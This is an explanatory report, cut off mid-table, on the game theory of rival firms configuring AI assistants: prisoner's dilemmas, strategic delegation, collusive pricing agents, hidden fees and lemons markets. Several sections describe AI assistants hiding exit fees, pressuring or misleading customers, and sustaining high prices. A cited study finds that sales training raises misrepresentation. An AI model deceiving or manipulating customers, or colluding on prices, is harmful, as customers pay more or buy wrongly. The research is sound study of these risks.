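# Competing firms and their AI assistants: can harmful configurations become a stable outcome that hurts everyone?

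## What firms choose when they configure an assistant, and what a mutually destructive equilibrium is

Many companies now use AI assistants to sell, set prices, bargain with suppliers, screen job applicants and handle claims. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then hold a conversation or carry out a task. A company that uses an assistant in its business is a deployer, and the company that supplies the underlying model is a vendor. One vendor may supply many deployers, including direct rivals. Two competing broadband companies may therefore run nearly the same assistant on their sales pages, but each company chooses its own setup.

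Competition over how assistants are configured could also hurt the firms themselves. Suppose two broadband companies each find that a pushy assistant, which steers callers to the more expensive plan and doesn't mention the exit fee, brings in more business than a candid one. If both companies switch to the pushy assistant, neither wins customers from the other, and both have to deal with the refunds, complaints and cancellations. Each would prefer that both had held back, but neither would gain by switching back alone. Economists have studied traps of this kind since 1950. Whether AI assistants create one depends on the payoffs, what firms can see of each other, and who ends up paying.

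### What a deployer decides

A firm makes six choices when it configures an assistant. It picks the model. It writes the instructions, which might tell the assistant to mention the cheapest plan first. It sets an objective, such as sales closed or customers kept, and may tune the model toward it. It also decides what information the assistant sees and how much of it the assistant remembers, what the assistant may do without a human's approval, and what the assistant discloses to customers.

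Small differences in how firms configure their agents can change market prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had AI pricing agents compete in simulated markets under different setups. Agents that read the raw history of their own and their rival's prices and named one price every period could keep prices well above the competitive level. Agents that read a summary of past results and issued a spread of possible prices only every 25 periods let prices drift down toward the competitive level when they faced agents with the same setup. An inspector who checked only the prompts and which model each firm used could miss the difference.

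*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly treats model capability, choice of provider and prompt wording as separate decisions. Its experiments on supply-chain bargaining test which of them affect the result.

### One round

In a simplified example, each of the two broadband companies chooses between two settings, restrained and aggressive. Their monthly profits are invented and shown in millions of dollars. The first number in each cell is the profit of the firm on the left, and the second is its rival's.

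| | Rival restrained | Rival aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrained** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **Firm aggressive** | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

A firm's best response is the choice that pays it most, given what its rival does. If the rival is restrained, aggression pays 14 and restraint pays 10. If the rival is aggressive, aggression pays 6 and restraint pays 4. Aggression is a dominant strategy because it pays most whatever the rival does.

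A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Both firms being aggressive is a Nash equilibrium, since a firm that switched to restraint alone would drop from 6 to 4. If both were restrained, either could raise its payoff from 10 to 14 by becoming aggressive, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. A single round therefore ends with 6 each, even though both firms would get 10 if both were restrained. Agreeing beforehand to be restrained does not help unless something enforces the agreement.

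This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs: a player gets the most by defecting alone, less when both cooperate, less again when both defect, and the least by cooperating alone (here 14, 10, 6 and 4). The argument only requires a firm to know its own payoffs, which is about all a company can usually count on knowing. The firm doesn't have to know its rival's profits or trust its rival's judgment.

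The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first ran the game in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The players sometimes cooperated, although the equilibrium required them to defect every time. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred rounds with the same partner is a different game from one round, a distinction that is important later in this report.

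The trap comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of one firm's choice that falls on others. The first company to turn aggressive gains 4 and costs its rival 6. When the rival follows, it gains 2 and costs the first company 8. Their joint profit falls from 20 to 18 to 12, even though each firm raises its own profit when it switches. The effect gets worse with many firms, as on a common pasture, where each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow but shares the damage to the grass with everyone else.

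A bad outcome can also arise in a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. Firms would be in this situation if going aggressive alone paid less than joint restraint, but each still preferred aggression once its rival had turned aggressive. There would then be two equilibria, one good and one bad. Firms stuck in the bad equilibrium need a way to switch together, but once they have switched they will keep to restraint, whereas firms in a prisoner's dilemma will return to aggression unless somebody monitors them.

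When assistants make the moves instead of managers, the firms play a meta-game in which each picks a configuration and the payoffs depend on how the configured assistants then behave toward each other. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models this choice with two human principals who each pick an AI agent from the available set to act for them. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025), each side chooses a prompt, and an equilibrium is a pair of prompts where neither side can do better by rewriting only its own.

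In a single-round game, adding a layer of language models that instruct the players doesn't seem to remove harmful equilibria. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) treats the models as the players, each instructing its share of a population, and proves that the equilibria of this meta-game produce exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the underlying game.

Real assistants do not always play the equilibrium. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents in two standard games tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and described a situation in which both sides could gain. They add that the results depend on the prompt, the context and the model. This tendency to cooperate protects the firms only as long as none of them finds it profitable to remove it. If a cooperative assistant earns its owner 10 and a small change to the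 prompt would earn 14, the owner has a reason to change the prompt.

### When restraint survives

Rivals usually meet more than once, and the prospect of future rounds can restrain them, but not if everybody knows which round is the last. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) works through a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds. In round 20 there is no future to protect, so both players defect. Both can foresee this, so restraint in round 19 gains them nothing, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from round 1.

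Without a known last round the argument has nowhere to start. Suppose each broadband company adopts a simple rule: stay restrained until the rival turns aggressive, then be aggressive forever. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, is the classic source for threats of this kind. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. A firm that stays restrained earns 10 every month, which is worth

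10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

A firm that breaks ranks earns 14 once and 6 in every month after that, which is worth

14 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint pays at least as well when 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, which works out to

δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the monthly loss that follows. Here the gain and the monthly loss are both 4, so the fraction is 4/8, and a firm doesn't cheat as long as next month counts at least half as much to it as this month.

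That threshold is very low. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar next month is worth about 99 cents today. δ also includes the chance that the game ends before next month, because a game that may end at any time is mathematically equivalent to one in which the players discount the future. But a firm would have to see roughly an even chance of the rivalry ending within the month before the threat stopped deterring it. If impatience were the only obstacle, two rivals in this position could nearly always sustain restraint.

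In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report to the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues set two conditions for effective retaliation. It must cost the cheating firm enough to deter it, and the other firms must want to carry it out once cheating has occurred. The rule above meets the second condition, because aggression is the best reply to aggression. Whether it meets the first depends on how soon the other firms notice the cheating.

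Suppose a firm can be aggressive for T months before its rival reacts. The threshold for δ then rises from 0.5 to 0.5^(1/T), which is 0.79 for a three-month delay and 0.944 for a year. A patient firm with a secure market still meets the one-year threshold. But if the relationship has a 5% chance of ending each month, the firm's effective δ drops to about 0.942, just below the threshold, and restraint collapses. If the rival never finds out, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint.

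Rivals mostly see the results of an aggressive configuration, because the instructions sit on the deployer's own systems. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that this may be enough in a stable market, where a firm can infer cheating from its own lost sales. When demand fluctuates, a bad month may have nothing to do with cheating, and firms that punish on suspicion will sometimes start a conflict when the cause was bad luck. A broadband company whose profit falls from 10 to 4 knows that something has happened, but it may not know that the cause is a line in a rival's prompt. It could pose as a customer and test the rival's assistant, which would work better against a crude sales script than against an assistant that treats different callers differently.

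The threshold also rises with the number of firms. In the standard version of the model, identical firms sell an identical product, and a firm that cheats takes the whole market for one period. The threshold for n firms is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Clearing the threshold only makes restraint possible. The folk theorem, a basic result about repeated games, holds that when players are patient enough, almost any pattern of behavior can be an equilibrium, including permanent aggression. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

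Laboratory experiments offer limited evidence here. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, only about 49% of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game, compared with 14% where it could not.

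Part of the reason is that a player who cooperates with the wrong partner gets hurt, and the 0.5 threshold doesn't account for that risk. Dal Bó and Fréchette also use a stricter condition, under which restraint must have the higher expected payoff even if a player thinks the other side is as likely to be aggressive from the start as to retaliate only if provoked. For the broadband companies, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Their regression for the fifteenth repeated game, applied to the same payoffs, predicts first-round cooperation of about 43% at a discount factor of 0.5 and about 64% at 0.75 (calculated from their published coefficients). The players in these laboratory experiments could see exactly what the other player had done. Firms that have to guess at each other's configurations would probably do worse.

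### What counts as mutually destructive, and who loses

An equilibrium is mutually destructive in the weak sense if every deployer earns less than it would if all were restrained. The 6-and-6 outcome meets this definition because each deployer would earn 10 under joint restraint. An equilibrium is mutually destructive in the strong sense if every deployer earns less than it did before any of them deployed an assistant.

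The matrix doesn't show whether the strong form holds, because it leaves out what the companies earned before the assistants arrived. If each earned 5, then 6 is an improvement, though they have missed most of the gain available to them, but if each earned 8, the technology they paid for has left them all poorer.

In that second case, firms would need a reason not to switch their assistants off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the dilemma with a third option, sitting out, which pays the same whatever the other player does. When that option pays more than joint defection, joint defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player would do better by leaving. So if a company could get its old 8 back by withdrawing its assistant, the harmful outcome would not be stable. The strong form holds only where withdrawing alone pays less than 6, for instance because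 the rival's aggressive assistant would keep taking customers from a firm that has none. Anyone who claims that AI has made a whole industry worse off therefore needs to explain why firms cannot withdraw one at a time.

An equilibrium is mutually destructive only if it leaves every firm worse off. If a large firm earns 11 in the aggressive outcome while its smaller rivals' profits fall, competition has hurt only the rivals, and the large firm will oppose any attempt to change that outcome.

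The test covers only deployers, but other people can lose too. Customers may pay too much or buy the wrong thing, and people who never dealt with either firm may bear some of the losses. Some hypothetical cases show how differently the losses can be distributed.

| Outcome | Deployers | Customers | Outsiders | Mutually destructive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals cut prices until neither earns much | lose | gain | little effect | yes |
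| Rivals keep prices high | gain | lose | little effect | no |
| Pushy selling drives customers away from all sellers | lose | lose | little effect | yes |
| Insurers refuse valid claims and hospitals absorb the bills | gain | lose | lose | no |

High prices cause the most confusion. The same matrix applies if "restrained" means charging a high price and "aggressive" means undercutting. The firms still earn 10 each if both hold back, and the threat of permanent retaliation still keeps them there when δ is at least 0.5. But this restraint is tacit collusion, which a later version of *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes as the ability of a few firms to raise profits at consumers' expense without any explicit agreement. If AI assistants learn to keep prices up, that may be a serious harm, but it fails the strict test because the firms earn more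 than they would if both undercut.

The two problems therefore need opposite remedies. Anything that lets firms watch each other and respond quickly to a breach makes restraint easier to keep. That is useful when rivals are racing to mislead customers, but when the restraint is a high price, it helps the firms keep overcharging. A regulator who doesn't know who is losing could easily strengthen the wrong equilibrium.

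So any claim that competing assistants will drag an industry down has to get past four questions.

1. Does a firm gain by moving alone? If it does not, there is no race, or at most a coordination problem.
2. Who bears the cost? Unless it falls on every deployer, the outcome may be harmful but it is not mutually destructive.
3. Can anyone detect the move and punish it? Rivals can retaliate, but so can customers who leave, vendors who cut off access and courts.
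4. Does the outcome persist? A firm may find that it earns more by withdrawing its assistant, or a newcomer may win business by offering a candid one, and then the bad outcome was only a phase.

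## Choosing an assistant's goal as a competitive move

A pushy sales assistant makes money for its owner by pressuring customers. An assistant's goal can also make money for its owner by influencing the rival's assistant. When a firm gives its agent a goal different from its own because of how rivals will react, economists call this strategic delegation. Even a firm that cares only about profit may do best with an agent that pursues something else.

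Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that a delegate could commit a bargainer to a position, and John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, then worked out which goals rival owners would choose. In this meta-game, the only setting is the goal, which the owners give their human managers by paying them on a mix of profit and sales. The managers then compete, knowing each other's goals. To solve the game, one works out how the managers would play under every pair of goals, and then which goals the owners would choose given that play.

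### When agents choose quantities

Suppose two cement makers let AI agents decide how much to ship each month. The price is 100 minus their total output, and a unit costs 40 to make. Each firm can give its agent the true cost or instruct it to act as if a unit cost 28.

An agent working with a cost of k, and predicting that its rival will ship q₂, picks the q₁ that maximizes (100 − q₁ − q₂ − k)q₁. That gives

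q₁ = (100 − k − q₂)/2.

When both agents use the true cost, each ships 20 units, the price is 60 and each firm earns 400. Now firm A changes the cost its agent uses to 28. A's agent then ships more for any given output from B, and B's agent, which has information about the change, ships less because A's extra output will lower the price. Solving the two equations together gives 28 units for A and 16 for B. If B then makes the same change, both ship 24.

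| Cost in the instructions (A, B) | Output (A, B) | Price | Profit (A, B) | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40 | 20, 20 | 60 | 400, 400 | 800 |
| 28, 40 | 28, 16 | 56 | 448, 256 | 968 |
| 28, 28 | 24, 24 | 52 | 288, 288 | 1,152 |

Customers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

A gains 48 by switching to the false cost first, and B gains 32 by following. Using the false cost is therefore a dominant strategy, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 288 instead of the 400 it could have had. This equilibrium is mutually destructive in the weak sense, but customers gain 352, more than the 224 the two cement makers lose together, so a regulator would have no reason to protect the firms.

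A gains from the false cost only because B's agent cuts its output. If B's agent had kept shipping 20 units, A's agent would have shipped 26, the price would have been 54, and A would have earned 364, less than it started with. For A to match its starting profit, B's agent has to make a little under half of the predicted cut, down to about 18.2 units.

Fershtman and Judd's owners reach the number 28 by a different route. They put a weight α on profit and 1 − α on sales revenue. With revenue R and cost C, the manager then maximizes

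α(R − C) + (1 − α)R = R − αC,

so rewarding sales has the same effect as understating costs. In this market the equilibrium weight is 0.7, and 0.7 × 40 = 28. Against a rival that used the true cost, 25 would do slightly better and earn 450, but 28 is the only number that is a best response to itself. A deployer therefore doesn't have to lie to its agent about anything. An instruction to chase revenue and go easy on margins would do the same job.

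Fershtman and Judd also prove that owners' chosen goals approach plain profit as the number of firms grows, but firms in crowded markets still lose a larger share of their profit. With three cement makers, the equilibrium instruction is still 28, and each firm's profit drops from 225 to 108. With ten, the instruction is about 34.7, much closer to the true cost, yet profit drops from about 30 to 3.5 (calculated from their model). Margins in a ten-firm market are so thin that even this smaller distortion wipes out most of them.

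### When agents choose prices

The sign reverses when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price. Suppose each broadband company signs up 120 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price) customers, and each customer costs 40 to serve. If both agents use the true cost, both charge 60 and each firm earns 1,200.

Company A now tells its agent to act as if each customer cost 45⅓, which makes the agent softer. If B's price stayed at 60, A would earn only about 1,179. But B's agent responds to A's higher price by raising its own, so A ends up charging 63 and B 61. A earns 1,219, and B earns 1,323 without having changed its agent's instructions. B would still gain by making its own agent softer too, because both companies would then charge 64 and earn 1,344 each.

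Each firm does best here by choosing softness whatever its rival does, and both are better off when both choose it, while their customers pay higher prices. Fershtman and Judd describe the effect as a push toward the monopoly price, though in this example the price rises only a fifth of the way to 80, which the firms would charge if they colluded. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms that compete on quantity behave more competitively and firms that compete on price behave more collusively.

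Quantity and price competition differ in how the rival responds. A firm cuts its output when its rival produces more, but raises its price when its rival does. Economists therefore call quantities strategic substitutes and prices strategic complements. Fershtman and Judd draw the general rule that an owner will skew its agent's incentives in whichever direction makes opposing agents behave in ways that suit the owner. For example, if heavy advertising would cause rivals to advertise less, the owner rewards advertising.

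So strategic delegation favors aggressive assistants when rivals would back down, but it gives no general reason to expect assistants to become ever more aggressive. If a rival's sales assistant would match pressure with pressure, the same logic favors a gentler assistant, although the direct gain from winning customers may still outweigh this benefit. An agent that commits a factory's output or an airline's seats is closer to the cement case, where rivals back down. An agent that quotes prices for broadband plans is closer to the case where rivals respond in kind. Experiments in which firms choose pricing configurations strategically belong with the evidence on prices.

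### Whether a private prompt can commit a firm

Both examples require that the rival's agent know the goal and that the goal last. Fershtman and Judd defend this assumption for managers by arguing that firms seldom change their contracts and that repeated play would eventually reveal them. They add that each owner wants its manager's goal to be known. A system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer writes for its assistant, normally meets neither condition, because rivals can't read it and the deployer can rewrite it in a minute.

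When firms can hide their agents' goals from each other, the only stable outcome is for both to use the true cost. Suppose both cement makers have their agents use a cost of 28, and each ships 24 units. A then secretly restores the true cost. B's agent can't see the change and keeps shipping 24, while A's agent drops to 18. The price rises to 58, and A earns 324 instead of 288. B has the same incentive to switch. Once both use the true cost, neither gains by secretly making its agent more aggressive, because this is the earlier case in which A earned 364 instead of 400.

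The broadband companies' soft pricing breaks down in the same way. If both charge 64, a company that secretly goes back to using the true cost earns about 1,365 instead of 1,344, and the other company has the same incentive.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) is the classic source for the general result. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) states that a game played by agents under secret contracts has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game without agents. Secrecy therefore protects the cement makers and the broadband customers. A law that forced every deployer to publish its assistant's objective and stick to it would lower the price of cement and raise the price of broadband.

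Katz expects the conditions for his result to fail in most real cases. The result requires that everyone know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of controlling an agent, and that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, terms that an owner wrote only to manage its own agent can also commit the agent to a way of behaving toward rivals.

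An AI configuration seems most likely to work as a commitment when it comes from the vendor's training. A vendor may have trained its model to be accommodating for reasons unrelated to the cement market. If the deployers can't easily undo that training, and each knows which model the other uses, each also knows something about how the other's agent will continue to behave.

Secret commitments can be more effective in bargaining, because one side moves first. In an example from Gerratana and Koçkesen, a proposer can offer a responder either 1 or 2 out of a total of 3, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder acting for itself accepts 1, so the proposer offers 1. If the responder has hired an agent that will refuse 1, the proposer does better to offer 2. Even when the proposer can't see the agent's contract, an offer of 2 can be an equilibrium outcome, as long as the proposer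 expects that contract. An offer of 1 is also an equilibrium outcome.

The threat usually fails if the responder can change the contract after a low offer arrives, because by then accepting 1 is better than getting nothing. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that it can still work when the responder sees only what its agent did and not the offer the agent was answering. The responder then can't tell whether a request for easier terms is justified or the agent is trying to keep some of the money. An AI assistant can't keep the money, and its owner can usually read the transcript, so a deployer that wants its assistant to keep refusing low offers would need some other obstacle to changing the prompt.

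A public promise may have some effect even if the firm can secretly break it. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies owners whose agents have information they lack. The owners publicly announce their agents' contracts but can then rewrite them in private. Whether the announcement commits an owner depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on whether a rival's action directly helps or hurts the owner. A company that publishes principles for its assistant but keeps the prompt private is in roughly this position.

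A stronger commitment would require that rivals can verify the goal and that changing it takes longer than they need to respond. An outside auditor could publish the goal and report every edit. A vendor could host the configuration and require a month's notice of changes. Training the goal into the model makes it slower to change but doesn't let anyone outside the firm see it. Rivals might also infer the goal from the assistant's behavior, which would be enough if the deployer left the goal unchanged for long stretches.

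A firm can also protect itself by making its own agent rigid. If B orders its agent to ship exactly 20 whatever happens, giving A's agent a false cost only loses A money. If both firms give that order, a profit of 400 each is an equilibrium. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners still want an agent that can adapt, because they don't know future demand and costs when they set its goal. Firms usually buy an AI agent instead of writing a fixed rule for the same reason, but rivals can exploit an agent that adapts to them.

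### Misleading one's own agent

A firm may have reason to mislead its own AI assistant about the firm's goals, even when no rival can see the instructions. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) studies when an owner does best by being honest with its AI proxy, taking the other side's behavior as given. The most the owner can gain by misreporting exactly equals the difference in its payoff between the best action it could have steered the proxy to and the action the proxy takes after an honest report.

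Suppose an advertiser values an ad slot at 100 and its proxy bids whatever value the advertiser reports. The highest competing bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the advertiser does best by reporting its true value. If the winner pays its own bid, the advertiser always wins by reporting 100 but earns nothing, while by reporting 50 it wins half the time and earns 25 on average.

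Restraints on the proxy can create the same incentive. Suppose a prudence rule in that second auction limits bids to 40% of the reported value. The best bid is still 50, so the advertiser reports a value of 125 to get it. Dube proves that no guardrail can simultaneously change what the proxy does after an honest report, keep honesty optimal and leave the owner's best outcome reachable. In tests on production language models from five providers, honest reporting earned the owner less than it could have on every model.

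Dube imposed the cap in those tests, so they measure the effect of a bidding rule, not of vendors' safety training. The proofs also assume that the proxy doesn't change and that the platform follows its published rules. Still, the argument is relevant to whether vendors' defaults will restrain deployers. If a model is mild by default but an exaggerated instruction still produces aggressive behavior, competing deployers will learn to exaggerate.

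### When one intermediary plays for both firms

The two cement makers might let the same platform choose their assistants' goals. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, ask which outcomes an intermediary can sustain when players let it act for them, without assuming anything about the intermediary's aims. The answer depends on whether the intermediary can punish a player that leaves.

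Suppose the platform gives both agents the true cost, so that each firm earns 400. If the platform can't punish a firm for leaving, A can withdraw, run its own agent at 28 and earn 448 while B's agent keeps using the true cost. B can do the same, and the firms end up with 288 each. If the platform can punish, it responds to A's withdrawal by switching B's agent to 28 as well, which leaves A with at most 288. Neither firm then has a reason to leave. The switch also benefits B, which earns 288 instead of the 256 it would earn if its agent kept using the true cost.

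Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where every player has a dominant choice but a powerful intermediary can still sustain a different outcome. This lets the cement makers escape the dilemma, but their customers go back to paying 60 instead of 52, so from the customers' perspective the platform is running a cartel.

### Do language models play equilibria at all?

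The two-stage argument holds only if the agents respond to each other roughly as the theory predicts. If B's agent ignores A's new goal, A loses money, and if it responds by flooding the market, A loses far more. Yao and colleagues found that ready-made language models don't always play the equilibrium.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives a theoretical reason to expect better. The agents in the proof update their beliefs about a rival's strategy from the record of play. Each agent then draws one hypothesis about its rival at random, with likelier hypotheses drawn more often, and plays a best response to it instead of calculating the ideal reply to everything the rival might be doing. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the hypotheses drawn are close to the rival's actual strategy, so the responses become nearly optimal.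 Kang proves that if all the agents do this, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

The proof covers games that go on forever and where every agent sees every past action. The agents' initial beliefs must give some weight to what their rivals will actually do. The proof excludes a class of games in which learning and optimizing can conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, but it covers the prisoner's dilemma. A second version doesn't assume that agents know the payoffs, and each agent learns its own from noisy results. Kang relies on other research for the premise that language models update and sample this way, and the conclusion depends on that premise.

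Kang then tested Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, against copies of itself in five repeated games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a contest over marketing promotions. One set of agents used the model with no added procedure, another predicted the rival's next move and responded to it, and a third followed the full sampling procedure. In theory, looking one move ahead is often enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round, but generally not enough to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. The full procedure should sustain that cooperation. Kang reports that the simulations matched these predictions.

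The agents that did best followed a procedure Kang had built around the model, which differs considerably from an assistant given a paragraph of instructions. They also faced copies of themselves, while rival firms may run different models with different prompts. Kang's theorem, like the folk theorem, doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. For example, if the cement makers could see each other's goals and reset them every month, the formula used for the broadband companies implies that they could sustain 400 each with a discount factor of at least 0.3, but 288 each could also last.

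Editable prompts also pose a difficulty because Kang's agents learn from the record of a single, continuing strategy. If a deployer rewrites its prompt halfway through, its rival's agent has months of evidence about an assistant that is no longer running.

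## Winning customers by persuasion and concealment

A firm can also take business from a rival by making its own assistant more persuasive or less candid with customers, without influencing the rival's assistant. Economists have found markets where an honest firm can't win customers by exposing its rivals, so competition doesn't punish these tactics as is usually argued. Whether the firms themselves then suffer depends mostly on what customers learn.

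*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) defines deception as a specific claim that is demonstrably false or contradicts itself, and manipulation as pressure or misleading framing without a provably false claim. A broadband assistant deceives a caller if it denies the exit fee exists, and manipulates the caller if it invents a reason to hurry. It can also simply not mention the fee.

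### Why a candid firm may win nobody

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) studies add-on prices that sellers hide, such as the price of printer ink. In its model, some buyers don't think about the hidden price. If every buyer assumed that an unmentioned price was high, a seller would gain nothing by hiding it.

Suppose several companies sell the same service. It costs 50 to serve a customer, and each company charges a later fee of 20 that its assistant never mentions. Half the customers are unaware of the fee and pay it. The other half know about it and avoid it, at a cost of 5 in time and trouble. A company therefore collects 10 in fees from the average customer, and competition drives the headline price down until

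headline price + ½ × 20 = 50,

which makes the headline price 40. The companies earn zero. Unaware customers pay 60 in total, and informed customers pay 40 plus 5 in trouble.

If one company drops the fee and charges 50 upfront, unaware customers compare that with the rivals' 40 and go elsewhere. The company could have its assistant explain the rivals' fee to them, but customers who understand the fee can also avoid it, and then a rival's offer costs them only 45. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and they point out that concealment survives even when competition is strong and advertising is free.

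The honest company fails because the unaware customers subsidize the informed ones. If α is the unaware share, F the fee and e the cost of avoiding it, an informed customer pays 50 − αF + e at a company that hides the fee. The honest company wins that customer only if e is greater than αF. In the example, e is 5 and αF is 10, so the honest company loses. It would win informed customers only if the unaware share fell below a quarter, and no company gains by paying to educate enough customers to bring that about.

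Educating only some customers can leave the rest worse off. If the unaware share drops from 50% to 30%, the headline price rises to 44 and the remaining unaware customers pay 64 instead of 60.

This equilibrium hurts customers overall but not the companies, which earn zero here and would also earn zero if they all charged 50 with no hidden fee. Compared with that outcome, each unaware customer loses 10 and each informed customer gains 5. The net loss is the effort informed customers waste on avoiding the fee. An AI assistant could conceal the fee more precisely than a printed price list can, by mentioning it only to callers whose questions suggest they already know about it.

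### When hiding a price is profitable

Companies in that example earn nothing from the hidden fee because competition makes them lower the headline price by the same amount. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017) study markets where the headline price can't fall far enough to offset the fee. A bank, for example, might not want to pay people to open accounts, because that would attract people who only want the payment.

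If the cost is still 50 and the hidden fee is still 20, but no customer knows about the fee or can avoid it and the headline price can't go below 45, a sale at that minimum price earns 15. Two companies that split the market equally each earn 7.5 per customer in the market, and three each earn 5.

Suppose the service is worth 56 to a customer. A company that reveals the fee can take the whole market by charging just under 56, fee included, because its rivals' true price is 65. It then earns about 6 per customer in the market. Hiding the fee is more profitable when there are two companies, since each earns 7.5. With a third company, hiding earns each only 5, so revealing becomes more profitable and competition exposes the fee.

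If the service is worth only 48, less than it costs to supply, nobody who understands the full price will buy it from anyone. A company that revealed the fee would end its own sales as well as its rivals'. So every company keeps the fee hidden, however many competitors it has, and they all keep earning 15 on each sale to customers who think they are paying 45. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that a profitable deceptive equilibrium always exists when the product is socially wasteful.

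According to *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, a better product on the market can protect a worse one instead of driving it out. The better product draws away sophisticated customers, and a company that exposed the worse product would only send other customers to the better one as they learned the truth. The paper applies this argument to credit cards and mutual funds.

This implies that the worst AI assistants are the safest to sell deceptively. The companies selling them have no reason to want the deception to end, so this outcome is not a mutually destructive equilibrium either.

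### When lost trust hurts the sellers

The customers in both models never find out that they are overpaying. Sellers begin to lose when customers learn that sellers exaggerate but can't tell which ones do. George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average quality.

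Suppose many online sellers use assistants to describe a device. A good version costs 50 to supply and is worth 70 to a buyer. A poor version costs 25 and is worth 30. The assistants describe both as the good version, and buyers pay what the average device is worth. If a fraction h of sellers supply the good version, the price is 30 + 40h.

| Share of honest sellers | Price | Honest seller earns | Exaggerating seller earns |
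|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 0% | 30 | −20 | 5 |

Exaggerating always earns a seller 25 more, apart from one seller's tiny effect on the price, so it is a dominant strategy. Every seller then earns 5 instead of 20. This outcome is mutually destructive in the weak sense, and sellers bear nearly all of the loss because buyers pay only what the devices are worth on average. If the poor version were worth less than the 25 it costs, the market would close.

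Sellers can escape this trap once buyers can use reviews, returns or their own experience to identify who is exaggerating. The exaggerating seller then bears the loss of trust, and the threat of losing future customers can keep sellers honest in the same way that retaliation restrains rivals. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) builds a test market with pressure both to exaggerate and to be honest. Each AI merchant is told that it will lose buyers if it omits an attractive feature that a rival lists, and that sales also depend on a star rating. It isn't told that false claims lower the rating, so it has to learn this from its own results.

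### Training models to win sales

None of these models explains why an assistant would start lying if its owner never told it to. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training an assistant to make sales is enough to cause this. The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, by way of a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about traps that people all help to maintain even though none of them wants to.

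El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, the model read an Amazon product description and wrote a one-paragraph pitch, which it was told to keep true to the description. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played twenty simulated buyers, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each buyer read two pitches, commented on them and chose one. In two parallel tasks, models wrote campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles.

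Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the pitches that most buyers preferred. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict the buyers' comments. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. In sales, Llama won 56.3% of the choices after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback, where 50% is a tie. Qwen barely improved, winning 50.1% and 50.5%. The gains were between 2 and 5 points in elections and between 2 and 8 points on social media.

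GPT-4o then checked every message for harm on five measures. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in parentheses.

| Measure | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
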